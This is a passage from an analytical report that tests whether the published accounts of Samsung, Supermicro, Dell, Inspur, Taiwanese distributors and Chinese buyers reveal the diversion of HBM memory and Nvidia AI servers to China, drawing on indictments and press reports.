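China revenue fell by 18% in the quarter when it should have risen sharply, even though Samsung's memory revenue was still growing. It then barely changed in the quarter when it should have fallen.

At $200 a stack and 1,400 won to the dollar, 7 million stacks would have added about 2.0 trillion won to Samsung's revenue. If Samsung booked that under China, its other sales there came to 7.2 trillion won in the December quarter. Those other sales must then have grown by about 25% in the next three months, while Samsung's worldwide memory revenue fell by 17%. At $100 a stack, they would have had to grow by 10%. New Samsung phones, which go on sale early in the year, could account for some of that growth.

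This mismatch has several possible explanations. The estimate of 7 million could be too high, or Samsung could have spread the deliveries over a longer period. Patel and colleagues give the figure for the one-month gap, but then write that Samsung exported as much as possible "in that one quarter". Chinese customers may also have cut their orders for ordinary memory at the same time, for instance because their warehouses were full.

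It is also possible that Samsung never recorded the memory sales under China. If it sold the stacks to a Taiwanese distributor and classed the sale by the distributor's location, the revenue would presumably belong under "Asia and Africa". That line also fell in the December quarter, by 2.7 trillion won. But it covers markets where Samsung sells a lot of phones, and Samsung's worldwide phone revenue fell by 5.0 trillion won that quarter, which could easily have hidden a rise in HBM revenue.

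The rush may have happened, but Samsung's accounts provide no evidence of it. Samsung published no HBM figures comparable to Nvidia's for the H20.

### CoAsia and Faraday

A smaller company's accounts can be more revealing. In April 2025, *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) alleged that Samsung's HBM2E was still reaching China through Taiwan, citing a distributor's revenue as evidence.

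By their account, the rule restricted HBM stacks sold on their own, but not chips containing HBM, as long as the chips stayed below the performance limits. The alleged route made use of that difference:

1. CoAsia Electronics, which they describe as Samsung's only HBM distributor in Greater China, supplied HBM2E to Faraday, a firm that designs chips for other companies.
2. Faraday had the packaging company SPIL mount the memory next to a cheap processor made with an old manufacturing process.
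3. Faraday shipped the resulting package to China.
4. Chinese companies removed the memory and used it in other chips.

They wrote that they "think" the packages used weak solder that melts at a low temperature so that the memory would come off easily, which is an inference about intent. They described the shipments as technically allowed, but in September Patel and colleagues called the same arrangement smuggling and said the chips in the packages didn't work. Their accounts of the route include no reply from CoAsia, Faraday or SPIL.

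The financial evidence is CoAsia's revenue, which "exploded" in 2025, just after the rule came into force. SemiAnalysis raised the matter privately in late January and published it in April. By September, Patel and colleagues believed the trade had stopped, because CoAsia's revenue had returned to normal.

A rise followed by a fall is better evidence than a rise alone. Rising memory prices or a big new customer could explain why a distributor's revenue went up after the rule, but they are less likely to explain why that business also disappeared after the alleged scheme became public. Customers hurrying to buy electronics before new tariffs could still produce the same pattern. CoAsia's total revenue also doesn't show how much came from HBM, so the case for the route depends on whatever SemiAnalysis learned from other sources.

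CoAsia's revenue is worth watching because the company is small. A million HBM stacks at $200 each would be worth $200 million, or about 3% of Samsung's China revenue in the March 2025 quarter. A sale of that size could transform a small distributor's accounts, but nobody would notice it in Samsung's, particularly if Samsung booked it under Taiwan's region instead of China's.

### From stacks to accelerators

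SemiAnalysis converts its HBM estimate into a number of Huawei chips. Patel and colleagues put China's total supply of foreign HBM at 13 million stacks, including the 11.4 million directly from Samsung, and say this is enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs. That implies eight stacks per chip:

13 million ÷ 8 = 1.625 million

TechPowerUp (2025) lists the 910C's memory capacity as 128 gigabytes, which fits this number, since it would be eight stacks of 16 gigabytes each. At eight stacks per chip, the 7 million stacks from December 2024 would be enough for 875,000 chips.

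The 13 million figure is hard to check, and SemiAnalysis has described it in two ways. Its April report gave it as Huawei's stockpile from before the ban. Its September report gave the same number for China as a whole, and included other suppliers and "methods of shipment". Both can be right only if Huawei ended up with practically everything. Reuters reported that Baidu was also stockpiling, so some of the memory may have gone into other companies' accelerators.

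The conversion also assumes that no stacks are wasted. If Huawei lost 10% of them to damage or faulty assembly, the rest would be enough for about 1.46 million chips. Huawei would also need enough processor dies. Each 910C contains two, so 1.6 million chips would require about 3.2 million dies. SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei obtained 2.9 million from TSMC, some of which it used in the older 910B. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC would have had to supply the rest. The 1.6 million figure is therefore the maximum number of chips the memory supply would allow, not an estimate of how many Huawei made.

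Patel and colleagues give lower production figures for Huawei, with 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and a forecast of 805,000 for 2025. Even at eight stacks per chip, these would use 10.5 million stacks, leaving 2.5 million of the 13 million unused. As many as 5 million would be left over if the 910B, which has only one processor die, also has half the memory. Yet Patel and colleagues expected China to run short of HBM by the end of 2025. Chips made before 2024, other Chinese designers' chips and assembly losses could account for the leftover stacks, or the 13 million figure could be too high.

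## What server makers' accounts show

A server maker is at least one step closer to the final user than Nvidia or a memory maker, and it often deals with that user directly. According to Supermicro's *Form 10-K* (2025), its staff often work out a system's configuration with the end customer's engineers, even when a reseller makes the sale. Supermicro also supports servers on site, which requires knowing where they are.

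But customers don't have to buy that support. Services and software brought in $330.5 million in the year to June 2025, or 1.5% of Supermicro's revenue. A buyer who never asks for a repair can resell a server or send it to another country without Supermicro hearing about it. Supermicro's distributors and resellers also sold its products to thousands of end users over three years.

### Supermicro's sales to Asia

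Supermicro sorts its revenue by shipping location, which makes its accounts more useful for tracing chips than Nvidia's. If a buyer has servers delivered to its own data centre and leaves them there, the shipping location is also the end-use location. (Supermicro's fiscal years end on 30 June, so its fiscal 2025 ended five months after Nvidia's.)

Revenue from Asia was $1.1 billion in fiscal 2023, $2.9 billion in fiscal 2024 and $5.5 billion in fiscal 2025, according to *Note 4. Revenue* in the same 10-K. Its share of the total rose from 15% to 25%. Combining the annual figures with those in Supermicro's 10-Q for the quarter to March 2025 gives a more detailed picture, in $ million:

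| Period | United States | Asia | Asia's share of total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2023 | 4,225 | 882 | 15% |
| January–March 2024 | 2,685 | 765 | 20% |
| April–June 2024 | 3,277 | 1,266 | 24% |
| July–December 2024 | 8,088 | 1,723 | 15% |
| January–March 2025 | 2,768 | 1,354 | 29% |
| April–June 2025 | 2,196 | 2,417 | 42% |

In the quarter to June 2025, Supermicro delivered more to Asia than to the United States. Converge Digest reported that Asian revenue had risen 76% in the March quarter, which implies about $770 million in the December quarter. Deliveries to Asia therefore tripled between the December and June quarters.

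Thailand accounted for a large part of the revenue from Asia. *Note 15. Segment Reporting* lists only two countries for fiscal 2025, the United States with 59.4% of revenue and Thailand with 10.9%, or about $2.4 billion. No foreign country had reached 10% in either of the two previous years, so Thailand's total in fiscal 2024 was below $1.5 billion. The other $3.1 billion from Asia has no breakdown by country and could include deliveries to Malaysia, Singapore, Taiwan, Japan or China itself.

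Much of the money probably paid for accelerators. One supplier provided 68% of Supermicro's purchases in the March 2025 quarter. Supermicro doesn't name it, but Nvidia is the obvious candidate. Supermicro also sells ordinary servers and doesn't break down product sales by region, so accelerators could account for a larger or smaller share in Asia than they do overall.

Four unnamed customers each provided at least 10% of Supermicro's fiscal 2025 revenue, or about $2.2 billion. Only three had been above 10% after nine months. If those three stayed above 10% for the full year, the fourth had bought less than $1.62 billion by the end of March and at least $2.20 billion by the end of June, so it spent at least $575 million in the last quarter. Asian revenue jumped that quarter, but European revenue almost tripled, and Supermicro doesn't disclose where its large customers are.

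### The indictment of March 2026

On 19 March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment against three men. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, director and senior vice president of Supermicro, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that the men conspired to send servers to China without licences, using a South-east Asian company it calls "Company-1" as the buyer.

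Company-1 allegedly bought about $2.5 billion of servers between 2024 and 2025 at the defendants' direction. Prosecutors say servers worth at least $510 million went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), the indictment refers to Nvidia's H100, H200 and B200. US authorities arrested Liaw and Sun, but Chang was still a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. All three are presumed innocent unless convicted.

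Supermicro is not a defendant. Its chief executive, Charles Liang, wrote that the company had been deceived and had cut ties with the three men. Supermicro announced Liaw's resignation from the board the day after prosecutors unsealed the indictment, and its independent directors opened an investigation. Fortune (2026) pointed out that the company had broken export rules before.

Supermicro's internal records contained much more than its published accounts, which showed investors only totals for a continent and, later, one country. Orders and end-user documents named Company-1 as the user, and leases indicated that it had enough data-centre space for the servers. Prosecutors allege that the documents and leases were false. Supermicro's compliance staff had been suspicious of the account, and as they saw Company-1's orders grow, they held back shipments and began audits. Liaw and Chang allegedly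 worked to have the holds removed.

### Could a reader have noticed?

Bloomberg's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026) identified Company-1 as OBON, a Bangkok company that plays a key part in Thailand's national AI effort. It cited unnamed people familiar with the matter and said the Chinese technology group Alibaba was one of several end customers. Alibaba denied a business connection in a reply to Reuters. Nvidia told Reuters it expected strict compliance from its partners and would keep working with the government to enforce the rules.

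If Bloomberg's sources are right, the Thai figure probably includes some of the alleged sales. Prosecutors say many of the servers went from the United States to Supermicro's facilities in Taiwan and then to Company-1 elsewhere in South-east Asia. Supermicro would have booked the revenue under the country where Company-1 took delivery, because the stop in Taiwan was not a sale. A company based in Bangkok most likely took delivery in Thailand, though it could have used a warehouse in another country.

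The $2.4 billion for Thailand and the $2.5 billion for Company-1 are similar amounts, but they cover different periods. The Thai figure runs from July 2024 to June 2025 and includes every customer there, while prosecutors' total could include purchases from early 2024 or late 2025. The overlap could be almost complete or less than half.

Comparing Company-1's purchases with Supermicro's sales to all of Asia doesn't depend on Bloomberg's sources. Supermicro delivered $7.5 billion of goods to Asia from January 2024 to June 2025. If Company-1 had made all $2.5 billion of its purchases by then, it accounted for a third of that total. If it had made them all within fiscal 2025, they would have been 11% of that year's revenue, making it one of the four large customers. If it had spread them evenly over two years, it would have stayed well below the 10% threshold.

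So the alleged scheme was big enough to affect the published figures, and a careful reader could have seen that something unusual was happening. The first sign came on 12 May 2025, when Supermicro reported that quarterly revenue from Asia was up 77% from a year earlier. Thailand appeared by name in the figures on 28 August 2025, more than three months after the $510 million of servers had allegedly gone to China and almost seven months before the indictment.

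That reader could also have checked whether so many servers were likely to be running in Thailand. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) describes an unrelated order of 27 restricted servers for about $7.6 million, or $281,000 each. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy about 8,500 servers. A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so 8,500 of them would need around 85 megawatts before cooling. That is slightly more than the 80 megawatts that Singapore allowed for new data centres when it ended its moratorium. The estimate is crude, because Blackwell servers cost more and use more power, and some of the revenue came from other products, but the reader could have used it to ask whether Thai data centres had that much capacity.

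That question had innocent answers. OBON was involved in Thailand's national AI programme. Thai data centres could also have been renting computing power to Chinese companies, which was widely thought to be lawful at the time. Or a distributor could have received the servers in Thailand and resold them in neighbouring countries. The accounts would look the same in each case, so they could have justified an inspection but not an accusation.

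Nvidia's accounts would have been less helpful, because they record only the sale to Supermicro and would have given a reader no reason to look at Thailand.

Supermicro's table may not show a similar warning sign again, because the company has grown so fast. In Supermicro's *Fourth Quarter Fiscal 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), Liang put annual revenue at $39 billion, up from $22 billion. If Supermicro continues to name only countries that account for more than 10% of revenue, sales to a country would have to exceed $3.9 billion for it to be listed. Thailand's $2.4 billion would be 6% of revenue and would be counted only under "Asia".

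In the 10-K that first named Thailand, Supermicro said little about why the country had become so important. In the section on government regulation, it listed South-east Asia among the regions where it might need new licences, and warned of civil or criminal penalties for breaking the rules. Most of that section was about sales Supermicro could lose to competitors or delays. The company said there that the cost of complying with regulation, including export controls, had not been material so far.

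After the indictment, Supermicro (2026) warned investors, with its results for the quarter to March 2026, that the directors' review could lead to changes in earlier periods' results. It updated its risk factors in June in a *Current Report on Form 8-K*. A restatement wouldn't necessarily alter the table by region, because servers that reached China after Company-1 took delivery elsewhere would still have the same first shipping location.

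### Did sales cluster before May 2025?

The period prosecutors singled out, late April to mid-May 2025, ended around the compliance deadline for the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licence requirement that BIS never enforced. Supermicro says in its 10-K that the rule would also have limited how many advanced products each buyer and country could receive. Anyone using a South-east Asian company to supply China would have had good reason to act before the deadline.

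Servers worth $510 million were allegedly diverted in about three weeks, or about $170 million a week. That is much faster than the average of $24 million a week if Company-1 had spread its $2.5 billion of purchases evenly over two years. But prosecutors chose the period, perhaps because they had the best evidence for it. The press release does not link the timing to the rule, and says only that the scheme became "more brazen over time".

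Supermicro's quarterly figures are consistent with a rush. Revenue from Asia rose by $1.06 billion between the March and June quarters. If Supermicro booked the $510 million in the June quarter, that sum accounted for 48% of the increase and 21% of the quarter's Asian revenue. But Supermicro could have sold some of those servers earlier, since they had to reach Company-1 before anyone could send them on to China.

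Customers' non-refundable advance payments to Supermicro are a smaller clue. They grew by $116.7 million in the nine months to March 2025 but by only $11.5 million over the whole fiscal year, so they must have fallen by about $105 million between April and June, as Supermicro delivered goods that customers had already paid for. This fits with customers securing servers before a deadline, but the sum is small, and Supermicro doesn't report where those customers were.

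The rise in Asia also had other possible causes. Supermicro was moving to Nvidia's new Blackwell generation that spring, and its sales volumes had been low in the March quarter, so some deliveries may have slipped into the June quarter. If the deadline had been the main cause, Asian revenue should have dropped afterwards, but in the quarter to September 2025 Asia still accounted for 46% of Supermicro's $5.0 billion of revenue, or about $2.3 billion. These sales don't rule out a rush to beat the deadline, because BIS had dropped the rule in May.

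The indictment therefore supports the idea that deliveries to one customer were clustered within three weeks. Supermicro's accounts can't confirm this, because a quarterly total doesn't show whether a server was delivered on 10 May or 10 June.

### Dell and Inspur

Dell discloses much less about where it sells its products. It splits its revenue between the United States and all foreign countries combined, and names a foreign country only if it accounts for more than 10% of the total. Dell's revenue in the year to January 2025 was $95.6 billion, so it could have sold more than $9 billion of products in one country without naming it. Its AI server shipments worldwide were worth about $10 billion that year. Sales as large as Supermicro's in Thailand would have been 2.5% of Dell's revenue, and changes in laptop sales could easily have hidden them.

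Inspur is a Chinese server maker, so its sales in China are expected, and the question is which chips its servers contain. Its main listed company, Inspur Electronic Information, publishes accounts in Shenzhen that split revenue between China and overseas. They also give the five largest customers' combined share of sales and the five largest suppliers' combined share of purchases. The company's revenue grew by about three-quarters in 2024, to roughly 115 billion yuan ($16 billion).

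That growth is weak evidence about controlled chips, because Inspur's customers could have been buying servers with H20s, which needed no licence for China at the time, with Chinese accelerators, or with no accelerators. The supplier figures are also of limited use because they give only a combined share for five companies, without naming Nvidia or giving the value of each product.

In March 2023, BIS put Inspur's parent group on the Entity List, a list of organisations that American companies need a licence to supply. Two years later it added Inspur's Shenzhen-listed company and several other subsidiaries, including one in Taiwan. It did not name Aivres, Inspur's US unit, either time.

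Aivres is based in California, so Nvidia's sales to it are not exports. The licence rules apply when Aivres sells the chips on to buyers abroad. Until November 2026, those rules let Aivres supply a non-Chinese cloud company in Singapore that rented computing power to Chinese customers. Megaspeed, for example, reportedly bought servers through Inspur's US unit.

The accounts show little about Aivres, a Chinese-owned company. It publishes none of its own, and any of its sales that Inspur consolidates are included in a single overseas total. Nvidia's table may count Aivres's purchases as either American or Chinese. Aivres could therefore sell a server containing Nvidia chips to a data centre in Malaysia without Nvidia, Aivres or Inspur publishing a figure for Malaysia.

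### Singapore and Earthmade

Prosecutors in Singapore also charged three men with fraud in February 2025, accusing them of misleading suppliers about who would receive their servers. They valued the transactions at about $390 million. A minister said that Dell and Supermicro had supplied the servers to companies in Singapore, which sent them on to Malaysia, and that the government did not know whether Malaysia was the final destination.

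Nvidia's figure for its shipments to Singapore would have excluded these servers if Dell and Supermicro built them elsewhere. Supermicro's accounts wouldn't have revealed the sales either. They never listed Singapore separately, and even if Supermicro had made all $390 million of the sales in 2024, that would have been about a tenth of the $3.8 billion of goods it delivered to Asia that year. Dell's accounts would have included the sales in a single figure for all countries outside the United States.

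In a separate American case, the Department of Justice alleges that a man claiming to act for a Thai company ordered 750 servers from an unnamed California hardware company in October 2023. The order was worth about $170 million, and 600 of the servers contained a controlled chip. Prosecutors say the servers were intended for China. The seller records revenue only when it delivers, so an order that fell through would not appear in its sales by region.

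Sometimes the first invoice goes to a buyer in the United States. On 1 October 2026, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer, a small server business near Los Angeles. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) alleges that he used false paperwork to send restricted servers worth more than $300 million to China through third countries. The charges, which remain unproven, are conspiring to break export-control laws, smuggling and conspiring to launder money.

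Kovar reports that the alleged sales took place in 2023 and 2024 and that the servers went through Malaysia and Singapore. According to the indictment, Earthmade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies between January and October 2024. The order for 27 servers was one of Earthmade's orders, and those servers travelled from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. An alleged co-conspirator later told a Malaysian official that they had gone on to a buyer in China.

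Earthmade is privately owned and publishes no accounts, so an outside reader would have had to look for its purchases in the server maker's accounts. The Department of Justice didn't name the server maker. Earthmade's website mostly offered Supermicro servers, along with one from Dell, but this doesn't show who made the servers in the indictment. If Earthmade took delivery in California, the manufacturer would have correctly reported an American sale, and a reader looking for diversion in the Asian figures would have missed it. If the manufacturer was Supermicro, $300 million over two years would have been a small part of its US revenue, which reached $10.2 billion in fiscal 2024 alone.

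Payments were much more revealing, because a data-centre operator normally pays for the servers it is going to use. Payments of $176 million from two shipping companies are hard to reconcile with an ordinary sale. Investors can't see those payments, which are in bank records that investigators can obtain. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for chips that can prove their location, notes that investigators in such cases worked from shipping and payment records, months or years after the chips had moved.

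## What distributors and Chinese buyers disclose

Taiwan's listed companies, which include many chip distributors and contract manufacturers that build servers for other brands, must report their revenue every month. These figures come out quickly but contain almost no detail. Among Chinese buyers, listed companies announce large contracts, and hospitals and universities publish some of their purchases. These records sometimes give a chip's model and price, but rarely how it got into the country.

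### Taiwan's monthly revenue reports

Taiwanese listed companies must post each month's revenue on a public website by the 10th of the next month. By 10 February 2026, 1,035 companies had posted their January revenue, according to TWSE's *Revenues of all listed companies* (2026). By contrast, Supermicro's investors did not learn how much it had sold to Thailand until late August 2025, up to 13 months after the deliveries.

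A company in Taiwan with the same customers would have disclosed the jump in its sales within days, but not which country it came from. Its monthly sales figure would have been a single unaudited total for the whole group, with no breakdown by country, product or customer.

Monthly figures should at least help to date a rush of orders before the AI Diffusion Rule's May 2025 deadline, which Supermicro's quarterly totals could not do. Wistron, which makes mainboards for Nvidia's accelerators, reported monthly revenue of more than NT$200 billion ($6.7 billion) for the first time that May. Lee and Li reported in *Nvidia surge powers Wistron to record revenue as AI server boom accelerates* that Wistron expected its AI server shipments to keep rising every month that quarter, as Nvidia's new GB200 systems went into volume production. The record may therefore reflect the new systems rather than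 orders placed early to beat the deadline.

One unusual trade can dominate total revenue at a small distributor such as CoAsia, but not at a much larger one such as WT Microelectronics. WT's revenue was NT$1.08 trillion ($34.6 billion) in the first 11 months of 2025, according to Liu and Strom's *WT Microelectronics hits NT$1 trillion revenue on AI-driven data center, optical demand*, so an extra $100 million of accelerator sales would have added 0.3%.

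Some distributors also comment on their sales in China, but it is easy to read too much into these comments. *China's AI server appetite fuels supply chain shifts and strategic growth*, by Huang and Wang, reports that WPG Holdings saw a marked surge in Chinese demand for AI servers in early 2025. At the time, Chinese companies could still buy H20s without a licence, and a distributor can also sell the memory, power chips and networking parts that an AI server needs.

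Weikeng Industrial's sales in China surged even though US export restrictions were hurting two large American chip companies there. Huang and Wu, in *Chip distributor sees revenue surge despite US export curbs*, attribute the growth to CPUs, the general-purpose processors found in every computer. Without that explanation, the surge would look like a possible sign of chip diversion.

Analysts draw similar conclusions from contract manufacturers' results. TrendForce cited a Taiwanese newspaper that attributed Foxconn Industrial Internet's strong second-quarter growth, with AI server revenue up more than 60%, to demand from Chinese AI companies. The growth is poor evidence of new Nvidia sales to China, though, because Foxconn also builds servers for American cloud companies and Nvidia sold no H20s to China-based customers between late April and late July 2025. Servers for Chinese customers would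 have needed chips from earlier deliveries or from another supplier.

### Albatron's record month

Monthly revenue totals can be misleading, as in the case of Albatron Technology, a listed Taiwanese company with 38 employees. It sells memory and is one of Supermicro's distributors. On 24 August 2026, prosecutors charged its chief executive over the resale of Nvidia servers to China. Two weeks later, Albatron reported August revenue of NT$4.55 billion, more than 19 times as much as a year earlier. That exceeded its revenue for all of 2024, which Stock Analysis' *Albatron Technology Co., Ltd (TPEX:5386)* lists as NT$4.44 billion.

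The timing suggests that the two events are unconnected. Supermicro had announced the first arrests and the seizure of 50 servers in May, so the alleged scheme had probably ended well before August. The Taiwanese financial news site 自由財經's *焦點股》青雲* (2026) attributed the growth to memory, which the AI boom had made scarce and expensive.

Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) describes the alleged sales, which involved Supermicro servers with Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell accelerator. Buyers had to be on an Nvidia whitelist and provide documents about the end user, and orders of more than eight servers required a site inspection. Flying Tiger, a server reseller on the whitelist, ordered 130. It was supposed to install them at Chief Telecom, a data-centre company that prosecutors say lacked the electricity and bandwidth for them. A manager at Nvidia's Taiwan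 office allegedly told Nvidia that the checks had been done.

Prosecutors say 74 of the servers reached China. According to PBS's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China*, 50 went through Indonesia, 16 directly and eight through Japan and Hong Kong. The authorities seized the other 56. Supermicro said its cooperation with the Taiwanese authorities led to the arrests of two former employees. None of the charges has been proven.

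It is unclear whether Albatron booked the servers as its own sales. If it did, its monthly reports could have revealed the scheme, depending on when it booked them. Assuming each server cost $500,000, all 130 would have brought in about NT$2 billion. A sale of that size would have stood out in August 2025, when Albatron's revenue for the whole month was about NT$234 million. In the first eight months of 2026, it would have been about 9% of the company's NT$21.7 billion revenue, and growth from the memory boom could have hidden it.

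Albatron's announcements to the stock exchange were even less informative. After the authorities searched its offices in June, it said operations were normal and its finances were not materially affected. On 1 July it added that it did not trade in server chips, according to the broadcaster 三立新聞網's *公司遭搜索、總經理收押「慘吞2根大綠K」 青雲連發3重訊* (2026). That could be literally true even if Albatron sold complete servers with the chips inside, and Stock Analysis lists GPU servers among its products.

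In a more specific announcement, Chief Telecom said that it had no right to interfere with customers' equipment and that it had met its duties to check its customers and report unusual AI hardware (陳, 2026, *青雲捲美超微AI伺服器走私摜跌停 是方摔6%急拉*).

The Taipei Exchange fined Albatron NT$1 million on 11 September, three days after the record revenue report. 三立新聞網's *違法轉運高階伺服器至中國！青雲高層遭聲押 櫃買祭百萬重罰* attributed the fine to serious failings in the company's internal controls over sales and purchasing. The monthly revenue total depends on those same controls. Prosecutors also allege that four false invoices helped divert about NT$39 million from the company, more than a third of its 2024 profit. False purchase invoices inflate costs, so they would not affect a report that contains only revenue.

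### What Chinese hospitals and universities buy

Public purchasing records in China can be far more precise than any company's accounts. A contract on Shanghai's government procurement website (上海政府采购网), *上海市政府采购框架协议采购合同*, lists every part of a server bought by Songjiang District Central Hospital. The server cost 451,316.50 yuan and has six Nvidia L20 cards, at 50,000 yuan (about $6,900) each, and two processors from the Chinese company Hygon. Nvidia made the L20 for China after the US tightened its rules in October 2023, so the purchase is not suspicious.

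Other contracts on the same website don't name the GPU model. A Shanghai research institute for traditional Chinese medicine ordered two cards that 上海政府采购网 lists only as Nvidia GPUs with at least 48 gigabytes of memory, at 60,000 yuan each. Both the L20 and the L40S have 48 gigabytes, and the L40S has needed a licence for China since October 2023. The price is plausible for either card but rules out an H100, which costs several times as much. The vague wording may be innocent, since a buyer who specifies only the memory can accept offers for several models.

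Universities have published purchases of more powerful chips. Soon after the indictment of Supermicro's co-founder in March 2026, Reuters reported that four Chinese universities had acquired Supermicro servers with Nvidia's A100 over the previous year. CRN's *Supermicro Servers With Nvidia GPUs Sold To China Military-Linked Universities* says that several universities "have acquired or are looking to acquire" such servers. The difference between the two is important because a university can invite bids for A100s without any supplier being able to deliver them, so a tender is evidence only of demand. An award notice shows that a supplier promised to deliver, and a signed contract adds a price. The strongest record is an acceptance report, in which the buyer confirms that the equipment has arrived and works.

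Even a completed purchase does not show when the chips entered China. Nvidia could sell A100s to China until August 2022, and a reseller may have kept some in a warehouse or bought them second-hand from a Chinese data centre.

The H200 is a more recent chip, so old stock is a less likely explanation. Procurement records show that a university with close ties to the Chinese military bought H200s in October 2026 despite being on a US export blacklist, according to AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026). But Nvidia was shipping licensed H200s to other Chinese customers around that time. The university's chips could have been smuggled into China, or a licensed customer could have received them lawfully and passed them on. Either would be a failure of the controls, but the chips would be missing from Nvidia's licensed sales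 only if they were smuggled.

The New York Times found records of nearly 400 servers with H100s, H200s and other Nvidia chips at three companies in China, according to The Straits Times' *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang* (2026). Nvidia said it had followed the rules and would strengthen its chip tracking. EconoTimes' *Chinese Filings Link Nvidia Partner’s Dell Servers to Shanghai AI Firm* (2026) reports that Chinese government filings link Dell servers bought by a Singapore company to a Shanghai AI firm.

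### Contracts announced by listed companies

Chinese listed companies have a reason to announce AI contracts before delivering much, because investors welcome the news. Hongxin's shares rose after a subsidiary agreed to supply AI servers for $207.6 million, or about 1.5 billion yuan. Yicai Global's *China's Hongxin Gains as Unit Inks USD207.6 Million AI Computing Server Supply* reported that the first batch, worth 500 million yuan, was due by the end of June and two more within the following 12 months. The two later batches therefore made up about two-thirds of the contract's value.

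The deal was part of a plan with the city government of Qingyang to reach 40,000 petaflops of AI computing power. Neither that target nor the $207.6 million contract value shows which chips the servers use. Hongxin also works with Enflame, a Chinese accelerator company, so the servers may have contained no Nvidia chips.

Paperwork for lenders can contain better evidence. In 2024, Sharetronic, a listed Chinese data-centre supplier, founded a joint venture, Guangzhou Fcloud, which soon became an official Nvidia cloud partner. Sharetronic then announced large hardware purchases and applied for bank loans to pay for the expansion, offering AI servers as collateral for some of the loans. The Tom's Hardware article *Chinese Nvidia cloud partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs* reports that Sharetronic gave a credit agency redacted invoices, most of which described the servers only in general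 terms. But Bloomberg saw two invoices, from May and June 2025, that listed specific models.

Tom's Hardware valued the 300 servers at $92 million, or about $307,000 each. That is close to the $281,000 per server in the Earthmade case and about five times the price of the Shanghai hospital's server. The price supports the claim that the 300 servers contained powerful accelerators.

Giving a lender a false invoice can be fraud, so a borrower has more reason to be accurate in an invoice than in a press release, but it also has a reason to exaggerate its collateral. Even a genuine invoice doesn't show who brought the servers into China, or whether the buyer knew that they had needed a licence.

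### How publicity changes the record

Hongxin's shares rose on the news of its contract, but Sharetronic's later plummeted after the Supermicro arrests. Investors who welcome a purchase can be alarmed by the same kind of purchase a year later. Once journalists start searching filings for "H100", a company that holds H100 chips has good reason to write "high-performance server" instead.

Companies have much less freedom over figures that the law requires. Albatron had to publish its August revenue, just as Nvidia has to publish some breakdown by country. But Nvidia could drop its footnote on Singapore, and a Chinese company can usually leave the chip's model out of an announcement. Companies under scrutiny are therefore most likely to omit the details that readers most need, while still publishing the totals. A fall in the number of filings that mention controlled chips would be weak evidence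 that companies were buying fewer of them.

The effect is not uniform. The blacklisted university's H200 purchase appeared in procurement records after months of press coverage of smuggling. Perhaps the staff who publish such records don't follow export-control news, or their purchasing rules leave them little choice. Older records are still safer to rely on, especially those written before anyone had a reason to censor them.

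### Capital spending as a ceiling

A company's capital spending, the money it puts into long-lasting assets such as buildings and servers, sets an upper limit on its accelerator purchases. Among the largest Chinese buyers, Alibaba and Tencent publish this figure. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, is private and does not publish comparable accounts, so estimates of its spending come mostly from the press.

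In February 2025 Alibaba said it would spend at least 380 billion yuan ($53 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, an average of almost $18 billion a year. Accelerators made up 66% of the price of the Shanghai hospital's server. If Alibaba spent everything on servers like that one, it would buy almost $12 billion of accelerators a year. Accelerators can make up a larger share of the price in servers with more powerful chips, but Alibaba also has to pay for buildings, power equipment, networks and ordinary servers. If it spent only half of the money on AI servers, it would buy about $6 billion of accelerators a year. These estimates use planned spending, so audited accounts would be a firmer basis for the ceiling once they are available.

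Even all $2.5 billion of the servers that Company-1 allegedly bought from Supermicro would equal only 14% of Alibaba's planned spending for one year. The budget is therefore consistent with both Bloomberg's report that Alibaba was one of the end customers and Alibaba's denial.

The total also doesn't separate Nvidia's chips from Huawei's or from those Alibaba designs itself, because the accounts record them all as equipment. Suppliers' figures don't help much either. Inventec builds AI servers for Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to TrendForce, but its monthly revenue figures don't show which accelerators the servers contain.

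The accounts give some indication of how much of the equipment is abroad. US and international accounting standards both require companies to report long-term assets in the home country separately from those in all foreign countries combined, if the amounts are material. Unlike the revenue tables, this split depends on where the assets physically are. A large rise in foreign assets could mean a Chinese company was building data centres overseas, although it could also come from warehouses or, under international standards, acquisitions.

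This check largely misses rented computing power. If Alibaba or Tencent pays a cloud company in Malaysia for access to its chips, the cloud company owns the servers. The Chinese company usually records the fee as a running cost, so its capital spending could stay flat while its use of Nvidia chips grew by billions of dollars.

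## Megaspeed: testing the accounts against one customer

Rented chips may still appear in a chipmaker's accounts as sales to the cloud company that owns them. Megaspeed, a Singapore firm that rented chips to Alibaba, is a good test case because journalists and US senators have published figures for how much it bought. A reader can compare those figures with Nvidia's revenue tables to see whether the tables showed any sign of purchases that large.

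Megaspeed reportedly bought nearly twice as much from Nvidia as Nvidia's accounts show for all customers headquartered outside the United States, Taiwan and China combined. Nvidia must therefore have booked a large part of Megaspeed's purchases as sales to other companies.

### From games company to Nvidia partner

AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026) reports that Megaspeed started in 2015 as 7Road International and belonged to a Chinese games company until 2023. The Business Times' *Everything Nvidia and Jensen Huang have said about Megaspeed* (2026) reports that a British Virgin Islands entity of Alice Huang, who ran Megaspeed until 2025, sold the company to its current Singapore owner on 10 November 2023, and that Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud partner four days later. Cloud partners sell computing power from Nvidia equipment.

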